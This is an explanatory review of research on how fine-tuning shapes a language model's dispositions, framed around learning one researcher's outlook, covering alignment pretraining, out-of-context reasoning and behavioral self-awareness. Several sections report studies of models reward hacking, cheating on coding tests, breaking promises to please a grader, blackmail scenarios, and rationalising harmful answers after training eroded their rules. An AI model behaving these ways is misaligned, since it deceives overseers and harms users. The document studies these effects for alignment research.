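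The reasons for a trait also show when it shouldn't apply. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and wrote examples in which it did. Each example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". The team thinks that data in which a trait always appears teaches a model to always show it. Their most successful description of Gemini's traits also explained how to trade them off and when not to follow them. If R mostly writes about results that deserve doubt, R's posts have the same bias, and a model trained on them might reject the fertiliser that worked on six farms.

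### An effect that faded with distance

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, had reported even larger effects than Anthropic's. They pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, about 1% of the text. The test questions described a scenario and offered two actions, one of them harmful but useful to the AI. Documents in which AIs chose well cut harmful choices from 45% to 9%. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Documents in which AIs chose badly had a much weaker effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the first set and leaving it at 40% on the second. After identical chat training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on the good documents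 chose harmfully 9% of the time and the model trained without them 34%.

In March 2026, OpenAI tested the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. OpenAI then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning, without safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

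On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original work. On most of the chat tests, which covered behaviors such as deceiving users and following OpenAI's rules, the copy with good documents and the copy with bad documents scored about the same. On the agent tests, which included coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, the average scores of all three copies were statistically indistinguishable.

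In every chat test, the copies trained on either set of documents did as well as or better than the copy trained on neither. The copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did best on a test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents may have made alignment more salient to the model, in which case it would have learned a topic rather than a character. Profiles of R could fail in the same way, by making a model bring up benchmarks more often without making it any better at judging them.

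### When later training pulls the other way

A model can pass a wide range of tests for a belief and still learn from new experience as if it did not hold it. The model in *Shallow Beliefs* was trained on documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. It then spoke well of reward hacking, kept to this view in debates with another model, and approved of its own hacks more than the original model did. The researchers next used reinforcement learning to teach it to cheat on coding problems. It became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents (misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36). If the belief had guided what it learned, its conduct outside the coding problems should have stayed about the same. Telling a model in the prompt, during the same training, that cheating was acceptable largely prevented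 the misalignment.

The documents did work when they didn't contradict an association the model already had. Another 19,000 documents described models that reward hack as preferring consequentialist ethics, the view that results determine whether an act is right. The original model made no such connection. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat, models gave consequentialist reasons for their moral choices much more often. The researchers conclude that documents, at this scale, can create a new association but can't reliably override one from pre-training. They used a single model and LoRA, so more documents or full fine-tuning might work better. If a model already expects skeptics to dislike industry labs, the conclusion implies that it would be easier to link R's name to a distrust of single benchmarks than to persuade the model that R, a skeptic, is fond of those labs.

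*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of models reciting a described character without having it. The models assigned trading crews to voyages. Some had trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares out work fairly and never mentions cost, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time.

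Then the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet in conversation it described the charter as well as before and still claimed to prefer following rules to making money. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then picked the more profitable crew.

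The 2% figure makes the documents look weaker than they are, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well. Only the 164 examples in that 2% showed which motive to follow. The same could be true of R's posts. If nearly all of them fit both "distrust companies" and "distrust single benchmarks", the few in which R doubts a university's result or accepts a company's may influence the model more than any number of profiles.

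Khursheed and colleagues tested a learned character more severely, using reinforcement learning that directly rewarded breaking its rules. In one experiment, they rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through training, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original gpt-oss-20b, but by the end the rates were about equal. What remained of the character was mostly a tendency to justify breaking its rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution first argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way in 34% of its harmful answers.

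The models kept more of their character outside the rewarded behavior. After training that rewarded cheating in code, the models with a constitution still cheated on simple text tasks about half as often as the original model. They also mostly kept their taught preference for certain cheeses, but their preference for America often faded.

### Why the results disagree

Later training explains much of the difference between these results. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning or training in reasoning, and OpenAI used both. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning after training on their documents, and the benefits persisted, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which the constitution also encouraged. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that this overlap may be why earlier studies found character so durable. Later training can also change which beliefs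 affect a model's behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 on documents about what its grader rewards. A late checkpoint broke a promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

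The documents also differed in content. Anthropic's were about Claude by name, discussed its principles at length and included stories that depicted an inner life. OpenAI used scenarios about assorted fictional AIs, and the model had to infer that these applied to it. OpenAI lists demonstrations and reasoning about a model's rules among the alternatives worth trying. Baines and colleagues have direct evidence that demonstrations help. They fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven clauses and tested the other two, which only the earlier documents covered. Training on those documents raised the rate at which models obeyed the two clauses from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for a smaller Gemma model. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that demonstrated the two clauses with ones that only described them. But detail and demonstrations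 can't have been decisive, since the charter documents had both and 164 examples still outweighed them.

Much of the contrast between Tice and colleagues' results and OpenAI's is explained by how closely the tests resembled the training documents. For each question in their first set, Tice and colleagues had generated an average of about 2,800 documents showing an AI making the right choice in a similar scenario. One reader discussing *Alignment Pretraining* on the forum LessWrong guessed that much of the effect came from this similarity. The second set of questions had no matching documents but kept the two-choice format and the general subject. In OpenAI's replication, the differences were smaller on that second set and mostly disappeared when the model was chatting or acting as an agent.

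Distance from the training material does not explain Anthropic's result, because an email agent contemplating blackmail is very different from an essay about a constitution. But the two companies' findings on blackmail differ less than their overall conclusions suggest. OpenAI's good and bad documents produced clearly different results on only two chat tests. One was a blackmail scenario, in which the model trained on the good documents behaved better. Kutasov and colleagues also compared many mixtures of documents by their blackmail rates, which would tend to favor whatever worked on that test. A single test far from the training material can therefore make the training look more or less effective than it is. For R, the fertiliser question should be accompanied by questions about medicine, history and hiring, with some asked by a user who argues back and none used to choose the training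 texts.

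## Inferring an unstated pattern from scattered examples

Whoever writes a profile of R has already inferred R's rule from the posts and stated it. A model trained only on the posts has to infer the rule itself, from texts that each show a judgment about one result. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al.) tests whether models can do this when the pattern is much simpler than an outlook.

They call the hidden thing $z$. It might be the identity of a city or the bias of a coin. One process, $\varphi_T$, generates training texts that depend on $z$, and a different process, $\varphi_E$, generates test questions that also depend on $z$:

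$$d_1, \dots, d_n \sim \varphi_T(z), \qquad Q \sim \varphi_E(z)$$

$d_1$ to $d_n$ are the training texts and $Q$ is the set of questions. The questions look different from the training texts and require knowledge from pre-training. The prompt contains none of the training texts. If a model can answer well only by learning $z$, a good score is evidence of inductive out-of-context reasoning. For R, $z$ would be the outlook, $\varphi_T$ R writing posts about benchmarks, and $\varphi_E$ R judging a fertiliser trial.

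### The unknown city

In one task, "City 50337" stood for Paris, and four other code numbers stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers wrote 5,045 statements about each hidden city, using several phrasings. About half gave its distance from one of some 500 known cities, and the rest gave a compass direction. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, because nearby cities would have made the task trivial. The researchers also shifted each distance at random by up to 200 km and rounded it, so that the model couldn't match it with a figure it had memorised. They trained ten GPT-3.5 models for one pass over the data, with new code numbers for each model.

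The models learned the training task well. For far cities that had not appeared in training, their distance estimates were off by 283 km on average. But a model could do this without knowing that City 50337 is Paris. If it has learned the distance to one town in Peru, it can guess about the same distance for a neighboring town.

So the researchers asked other kinds of questions. When asked which city the code number stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time. They could also choose the right country from a list of neighbouring ones. For the food questions, a model had to choose, for example, boeuf bourguignon over one dish each from Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Luxembourg. The models gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing. No training text had mentioned food, so a model had to get from the code number to France and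 from France to the dish without writing out the intermediate step.

A score of 56% would be weak evidence of learning if GPT-3.5 tended to answer "Paris" for any mystery city. The original model is a poor baseline because it usually refuses to guess what City 50337 is, which makes its score artificially low. For open-ended questions, the researchers therefore used a baseline with shuffled names. They measured how often the *fine-tuned* model answers "Paris" when the prompt contains any of the code numbers, and did the same for the other four cities. A model that always answers "Paris" is right about one city in five, so its score and its baseline are both 20%, while a model that has learned which number belongs to which city scores far above its baseline.

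A model trained on R's posts needs the same check. If it answers that R distrusts single benchmarks, someone should also ask it about a researcher who is happy with them, because the model may now attribute that distrust to everybody.

The researchers made the task easier by choosing famous cities, because the models did worse with lesser-known ones. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models identified it as Istanbul, even when the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The researchers attributed these errors to a strong bias from pre-training toward famous cities.

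### Coins and functions

The coin task tested whether a model can combine evidence when each example carries very little information. Every training text recorded a single flip of one of four coins. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time for half of the models and 80% of the time for the other half. Telling those two biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

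When the researchers asked which of the two biases a coin had, every model favored 80%. But models trained on 80% coins favored it more strongly, and the researchers could use the strength of that preference to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models correctly. The models had therefore learned the difference, even though it didn't show in which answer they favored.

The models also exaggerated, all putting the chance of heads above 90% for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time. The researchers don't know why, but suspect the models' earlier chat training or something in OpenAI's fine-tuning service. If the same thing happened with R, a model trained on posts that express doubt about four results out of five might do so for nearly all of them.

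In the function task, the models were trained on short Python programs that applied a function with a meaningless six-letter name to a whole number and printed the result. There were 19 functions, such as $x + 14$ and $x$ divided by 3 and rounded down. Afterwards the models could often write out a function's definition, which no training text had contained, and could work backwards from an output to an input. They learned $x + 883$, which probably did not appear often in pre-training. But the results were erratic. The models defined $x - 1$ correctly about 65% of the time and $x + 5$ essentially never, giving $x + 2$ or $x + 3$ instead. They did poorly on most functions that combined multiplication and addition, and did only slightly better than the baseline at feeding one function's output into another.

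How well a model predicted a function's outputs was only loosely connected to how well it could define the function. In a LessWrong discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, one of the researchers reported a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well each model predicted outputs for numbers outside the training range and how often it defined the function correctly. One model predicted 82% of such outputs correctly for $1.75x$ but gave definitions such as $2x$ and $3.5x$. The models described earlier had the opposite problem, since they could recite the charter but chose profit. A model might judge new results much as R would and still answer poorly when asked for R's rule, so a test for R's outlook should rely mainly on judgments.

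In all of these tasks, a code number or a made-up name marked the thing to be learned. In a further experiment, the researchers removed this marker. They picked two functions out of five, and each training text showed three input-output pairs from one of the two, without naming it or hinting that there were two functions. The models then had to pick out both functions from a list of the five. They beat the baseline but did poorly in absolute terms. This version is the most like R's case because, although the posts carry R's name, nothing in them marks the rule about single benchmarks as something to be learned.

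### Training on the examples or reading them

The researchers also put up to 200 training texts directly into GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions. Averaged over each task's questions, this worked worse than fine-tuning on every task. It essentially failed with the cities, the coins and a harder logic puzzle, and going from 10 examples to 200 helped little or not at all. Treutlein and colleagues take this as a sign that the models work out $z$ during fine-tuning. If GPT-3.5 can't infer the city from 200 distances in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so by recalling distances when it answers.

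This doesn't show that fine-tuning on R's posts would beat pasting them into the prompt. Fine-tuning used thousands of examples, and the researchers did not optimize the prompts or let the model reason in writing. Later comparisons favour the prompt when the test differs from the training material. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) gave models the same information in both ways and found that they could generalize more flexibly from the prompt. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages and found that fine-tuning did better when the test used the same language as the training, but the prompt was preferable for other languages.

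A question about fertiliser is far from R's posts, so these results suggest putting the posts in the prompt before trying fine-tuning, at least if they fit. Lampinen and Chaudhry also combined the two methods by having a model draw inferences from the material in its prompt and adding those inferences to the fine-tuning data, which improved generalization. With R's posts, the inferences would be guesses about R, and any wrong guesses would go into the training data too.

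### Newer models

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on the test questions in all four tasks where the researchers trained both models. In the city task, GPT-4 also did better on the training task, with an error of about 180 km compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. In the other three, it did no better on the training task, so a closer fit to the training data doesn't fully explain its advantage. The researchers are cautious about attributing the advantage to model size because OpenAI had not disclosed how the two models, or their fine-tuning, differed.

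These results are from 2024, and the models are now several generations old. Newer models do not necessarily do better, because the fine-tuning method also matters. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. When they applied LoRA to all of its layers, the usual choice, the model almost completely failed the test questions. When they applied LoRA to a single well-chosen layer, it did well on functions and had some success with cities. They think training a single layer works better because the model is less able to overfit by learning details of the training set at the expense of what the examples have in common.

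Wang and colleagues then found that, in most cases, the single layer had learned a *steering vector*, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations. Training such a vector from scratch, and adding it only where the code name appeared, also let the model answer questions about the hidden city or function. They suggest that the model already has a representation of, say, Tokyo, which it uses for questions about food, language and distance alike. Fine-tuning would then only have to find a vector that activates this representation, and the model could answer the questions using what it learned in pre-training. Two of their findings complicate this explanation. The learned vectors looked quite unlike the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activations for the real name and for the code name, and training runs that differed only in their random starting point produced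 different vectors.

The food question also needs a second step, from the country to the dish, and newer models are better at such steps. Ryan Greenblatt reports in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* that Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately, got 60% of questions right when they required chaining two known facts and 34% when they required three. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

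Those facts all came from pre-training. For facts learned in fine-tuning, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o could combine one new fact with one they already knew, but failed to combine two new ones. The food question fits this pattern, because the city's identity was new to the model but it already knew about French cooking. Suppose R's posts mention in passing that a little-known test suite is a single benchmark under several names. A model asked whether R would trust a result on that suite would need to combine this fact with R's rule, and it might fail if both were new to it. Putting the fact about the suite in the prompt would remove the difficulty.

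### From behavior back to a description

A model might also have been trained on a profile of R and later encounter unattributed judgments in R's manner. Recognising them as R's requires abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to the explanation that best fits it. For example, someone who sees a wet lawn infers rain, or a sprinkler if the day has been dry.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested this with three fictitious chatbots in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They reused Pangolin, which speaks German, and Albatross, which in this study gives only wrong yes-or-no answers. They also added Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing the three chatbots, with no examples of their replies. Then they put a few replies in one chatbot's style into the prompt, presented as the model's own, and asked the model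 for its name.

GPT-4o recognised one of the three chatbots, Pangolin, and GPT-4o mini recognised none. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, and the next most common name came up less than 1% of the time. However, it already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no replies to go on. It didn't recognise Albatross, and replies full of vowels made it *less* likely to call itself Axolotl. Both models were better at describing the behavior they had seen than at naming the chatbot it belonged to.

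The researchers suspect that Pangolin's name was easier to produce because it breaks into fewer tokens, but they note that this wouldn't explain why GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behavior more often than the others'. German may be easier to notice, since anyone can see at a glance that a reply is in German but has to check Albatross's answers to notice that they are always wrong. R's distrust of single benchmarks is more like Albatross's habit, because a reader notices it only by asking what each result is based on.

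In that experiment, the descriptions came from training and the replies were in the prompt. In a second experiment, both came from training. Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies in which the share of words beginning with vowels rose from 30% to 40% in the first round to above 90% in the last. A copy that had first been trained on the descriptions of the chatbots reached an average of 50% after four rounds, while a copy without that training took seven rounds. The first copy also called itself Axolotl more often than before for a while, but from the sixth round it did so less often than at the start. The researchers can't tell whether it had forgotten the name or had never made the inference.

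The faster learning is the more useful result for someone who has both a profile of R and R's posts. It suggests training on the profile first, the order Li and colleagues used. But Imran and colleagues tested for faster learning with only one behavior, and GPT-4o mini did not learn faster.

### How an outlook differs from a hidden city

The city task included a standing instruction, in both training and the test, that the models worked for a GPS company that gives cities code numbers and that they had access to the real names. This indicated what kind of thing to look for, whereas R's posts come with no such instruction.

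A city is also a single answer, while an outlook has many parts that can pull against each other. R may distrust single benchmarks, care about cost, and give some credit to a surprising result. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to this by giving GPT-4o preferences with five parts. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. One of them, called Macbeth, chose between apartments that differed in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. Macbeth always took the option $o$ with the higher total

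$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on the $i$-th attribute and $w_i$ is a randomly chosen weight between −100 and 100. The model saw 50 choices by each decision-maker and never saw a weight. On new pairs of options, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.84 with the true ones. When the researchers asked it to report its weights, the correlation between the reported weights and those it was using was 0.54.

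A model can learn several weights at once, including arbitrary ones that common sense wouldn't suggest, and 50 clean examples can be enough. But the new pairs were still apartments with the same five attributes. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the weights carry over to a different kind of choice, such as which car Macbeth would buy, and the question about fertiliser requires that kind of transfer.

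The evidence is noisy in both cases. In the city task, the random noise was as likely to make a distance too long as too short, so the errors cancelled out over thousands of statements. R's departures from the rule won't cancel in the same way. R may have been more trusting ten years ago or may go easier on friends, and more posts with the same slant would make a model more confident in the wrong answer. Coincidences in the posts could also mislead it, since Huang and colleagues found in five language models that fine-tuning links concepts that occur together, even when they are unrelated.

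Success may depend most on whether the model already has the idea it needs. If Wang and colleagues are right, fine-tuning succeeds in these tasks by activating something the model learned in pre-training. That doesn't limit a model to patterns it has seen before. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion noted that a model can talk sensibly about the function $x - 176$, or about Gandalf as a Martian pirate, without having seen either in training, because it can build them from familiar parts. An attitude such as distrust of single benchmarks is at least as easy to build this way.

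The risk is that the model infers something even more familiar. A model inferred Istanbul instead of Ankara because Istanbul is better known and roughly fits the evidence. A model might likewise mistake R's particular mixture of doubts for those of the standard internet skeptic, who roughly fits R's posts and appears far more often in the pre-training data. Only questions on which R and the standard skeptic disagree would reveal the mistake.

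*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) studies a mathematical model of text in which each document has a topic that determines how often each word appears. A reader who knows all $D$ possible topics needs $\log D$ nats of evidence to pick out the right one, so recognising one of 8,192 topics takes only about 2.6 times as much evidence as recognising one of 32. If the topic is new, the reader has to estimate the word frequencies from the document itself. A small network trained on just 32 topics did well on them, but on a new topic it did worse than if it had treated all words as equally likely. When trained on 8,192 topics, it learned to estimate the word frequencies of new ones. Large language models are trained on the work of a great many people, which is some reason to hope that they can do more than match R to a known type. But the result concerns inference from text in the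 context window, and fine-tuning may behave differently.

Finally, the amount of material differs. The function task used 96,000 training texts and the city task more than 5,000 for each city, all built to the same plan and nearly all relevant. R might have a few hundred essays, in which the judgments that reveal the outlook are mixed with descriptions of methods, jokes and thanks to colleagues. But the raw counts make R's case look worse than it is, because an essay may contain a dozen judgments, some with reasons, while a single coin flip provides little evidence. Treutlein and colleagues also did not test how few examples would be enough.

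They do warn that the many irrelevant documents in realistic text could make the inference harder, though they add that the text's variety might help. Models certainly learn unstated rules of grammar from ordinary writing. When researchers removed every direct example of a construction from a model's training text, the model still learned to prefer the correct form. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) traces such preferences to the remaining sentences that contributed most to them, and takes the top 60,000 as the indirect evidence for a construction. That number is a cutoff, and a model may need fewer, but a few hundred blog posts probably don't contain that many sentences. Everyone who uses a language also leaves evidence of its grammar in their writing, while only R's writing contains evidence of R's own version of the rule about benchmarks.

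## Reporting a disposition learned only from examples

A model that has inferred R's rule about single benchmarks might state it when someone asks about R. Someone could also ask the model whether it trusts a result that rests on one benchmark itself. R's posts never state the answer, so if the model says no and does distrust such results, it has correctly reported a disposition it learned only from examples.

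Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) named this ability behavioral self-awareness in *Tell Me About Yourself*. They fine-tuned models on economic choices that were consistently risky or consistently cautious, and the models could then describe their policy. Later researchers reused these tasks to find out how much of a model has to change to gain this ability, and what that change is.

### Other ways to be right about oneself

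Researchers also test models on their confidence, on recognising their own text and on detecting their own activations. A model could do well on any of these tests and still be unable to describe its dispositions.

A model that gives a date with 90% confidence is estimating whether its answer is correct. Plunkett and colleagues point out that it could do this by common sense or by checking what it has written, so a good estimate doesn't show that the model can explain how it makes decisions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a model whose mechanism for judging whether it knew of a person or thing seemed to operate separately from its mechanism for retrieving facts about them.

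Evidence on whether models recognise their own writing is mixed. In Lindsey's review of earlier work, one group found some ability to do so, while another found that models just picked the answer they thought best. Even a model that was good at this might recognise R's clipped sentences as its own but be unable to say what it doubts.

Lindsey's own experiments test whether a model can detect its activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text. In one, Lindsey recorded the pattern that text in capital letters produces, added it while the model was processing something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Unlike an injected concept, which is temporary, a disposition lasts from one conversation to the next and affects choices, so a researcher can compare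 what a model reports with what it does.

### Lotteries, insecure code and a word game

Bozoukov and colleagues took three tasks from Betley and colleagues. In the lottery task, the model trains on examples that favor the risky option, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. One test question is "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", which the model must answer in one word. Another tells the model that it has been fine-tuned to behave in a particular way when choosing between lotteries, and asks which way it thinks that is. A third asks it to rate its predisposition to risk from 0 to 100.

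In the second task, the model trains on software with security flaws, such as C code that leaks memory. Afterwards it has to say whether it writes secure or insecure code, or rate the security of its code from 0 to 100.

The third task is a game called Make Me Say. The model tries to get another player, who doesn't know about the game, to say a secret word, which was "ring" or "spring" in these experiments. The model fails if it says the word or if the other player works it out. In the test questions, the model has to identify the word it tries to get the user to say, for example by choosing from a list of ten, giving a dictionary definition or naming a film with the word in its title.

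A model could pass the first lottery question just by slightly preferring the word "risk" to "safety". The word game is harder to pass this way, because a general preference for the word "ring" would make the model lose. The model has to lead the conversation toward rings without mentioning them, and then name the word when someone asks.

### One layer, one direction

LoRA lets researchers control how much of a model changes. Let $W$ be one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and let $x$ be the $k$ numbers that enter it. The original model computes $Wx$ at this point. With LoRA, it computes

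$$h = \left(W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)x$$

Training keeps $W$ fixed and adjusts $B$, a $d \times r$ matrix, and $A$, an $r \times k$ matrix. Here $r$ is the *rank*, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor that the researchers choose. Full fine-tuning would adjust $dk$ numbers, whereas LoRA adjusts $r(d+k)$. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, that is 16 million for full fine-tuning and 8,000 for LoRA at rank 1.

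At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$, so the formula becomes

$$h = Wx + \alpha\,(a\cdot x)\,b$$

Here $a\cdot x$ is a single number that depends on the input, so LoRA can only add some multiple of the fixed direction $b$. If $a\cdot x$ is also about the same for every input, the added term is roughly constant, and fine-tuning has only added a steering vector to the model's activations.

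Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning comes close to this even when it could do more. They trained Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices with LoRA at rank 64 in a single layer, which allows for 64 independent directions. They recorded the vectors LoRA added at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in a passage about Admiral Nelson chasing the French fleet in 1805. They compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Ignoring the sign, almost every pair scored close to 1, so LoRA was adding much the same direction in the naval passage as in the training example.

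Because this comparison ignores sign and length, they also tested a fixed vector directly. They trained one from scratch and added it at the last position before the model's answer. The model reported its attitude to risk at least as well with the vector as with LoRA.

They also checked which words the direction added by LoRA would favor if it acted directly on the model's output. For a model trained to choose safely, the top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering", Chinese and Russian words for reducing, and the apparently unrelated "clarinet".

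Bozoukov and colleagues extended this work to the other two tasks. They compared rank-1 LoRA on one matrix in one layer with rank-32 LoRA in every layer. They also extracted a vector from the activations that LoRA had changed, and trained another vector directly. They used a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters for the lottery task, a Qwen model with 32 billion for the code task, and a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion for the word game. The table gives the share of answers that counted as self-aware.

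| Task | Rank 1, one layer | Rank 32, all layers | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Word game, "ring" | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Word game, "spring" | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

A rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, did about as well as the much larger one, except in the word game, where it did somewhat worse. The rank-1 figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best-performing layer for each task. A single vector recovered nearly all of the effect, which is not very surprising at rank 1, since the LoRA can only add one direction. Wang and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because their LoRA mostly used one direction even though it could have used many.

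*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also supports this picture. It compares a model's activations on the first few words of random text before and after fine-tuning. Adding the difference to the model's activations makes it write text that resembles the fine-tuning data. The paper also warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training. Ten years of R's posts are much more varied than a set of lottery choices, so a single vector might not capture what a model learns from them.

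### Separate vectors for separate habits

Bozoukov and colleagues trained copies of the same Qwen model on the lottery and code tasks and found that the vectors were almost unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. The vectors might have been similar if fine-tuning had switched on a general ability to describe oneself. Partly because of this result, Bozoukov and colleagues concluded that self-awareness is domain-specific, and they suggest that models may be adopting "self-aware personas" for particular contexts.

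But low similarity is weak evidence, since Wang and colleagues got different vectors even when they repeated the training for the same function. Bozoukov and colleagues also removed the part of each lottery vector that pointed along a code vector, and the model still gave self-aware answers at least 92% of the time. But when the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.27 or less, this leaves at least 96% of the lottery vector's length, so the removal could hardly have made a difference.

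They also added each task's vectors to the model and asked it the other task's questions. With lottery vectors, the model gave the answers expected of an insecure coder only 18% to 22% of the time. With code vectors, it gave the answers expected of a risk-taker 10% or 11% of the time. This can't rule out a general ability either, because a model with only a lottery vector presumably still writes secure code, so "secure" would be the correct answer. The test does rule out the cruder explanation that the vectors make a model describe itself as bad or dangerous whatever the question.

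On either interpretation, each of R's habits needs its own test.

### When the behavior changes again

A report of a disposition should change when the disposition does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, using GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. They trained the models on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Both kinds of training can make a model broadly harmful, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse this effect.

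At each stage, they measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts and kept the worst of ten responses to each. They also had the models rate themselves in four ways. Some were direct, such as choosing between "harmless" and "harmful" or giving a number. In an indirect one, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for one of the traits. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the original models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness. The table gives averages over the three model sizes.

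| Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings tracked the behavior scores, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across all 15 versions of the models. The self-ratings also reflected a trait that the training data had not shown directly, since wrong answers to trivia questions are not insults or dangerous advice. If training on R's posts gave a model a contempt for industry labs that R doesn't share, the model's self-report might reveal it, which would be a useful warning.

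But the self-ratings could make a model look more fully repaired than it was. After the models were trained on correct trivia answers, their measured harmfulness was still six times its original level, while their self-rated harmfulness had dropped to 0.14. Much of this gap comes from the smaller models. Measured harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18 in the full GPT-4.1, but mini and nano stayed more harmful than their self-ratings suggested. Part of the gap may also come from comparing a worst-of-ten score with an average. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model may simply learn to describe itself as harmful during fine-tuning, as it learns other behaviors, without examining itself.

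### Reporting numbers

Plunkett and colleagues tested much more precise reports than "risky" or "harmful". After training GPT-4o on the choices of Macbeth and the other invented decision-makers, they showed it two options and asked it to rate how heavily it weighed each attribute, from −100 to 100. They told it not to give its decision, so it couldn't work out the weights from a choice it had just written.

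The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54, so the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights. Common sense doesn't explain this correlation, because the weights were random and as likely to favor low ceilings as high ones. When the original GPT-4o answered the same questions, its reports had a correlation of only 0.10 with the fine-tuned model's weights. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the correlation was 0.50 after fine-tuning and −0.01 before.

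The researchers then fine-tuned the models again on the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. GPT-4o's correlation rose to 0.74. For 100 new characters whose preferences it had not been trained on, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. The highest correlation observed in people is about 0.80.

It is debatable how much of this is *self*-awareness. The training examples paired an instruction to imagine being Macbeth with Macbeth's choice, so the model may have inferred the weights of a named character, much as other models inferred the identity of a numbered city. These results are therefore better evidence about whether a model could answer "What matters most to R?" than about whether it could answer "What matters most to you?"

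### One cause for both

The simplest explanation of the lottery results is that a single change causes both the behavior and the report. As with the hidden cities, fine-tuning may only activate a representation from pre-training, here of an attitude to risk. The model would use this representation both to choose between gambles and to answer the question "risk or safety?", so its report would be accurate even though it has never observed its own choices.

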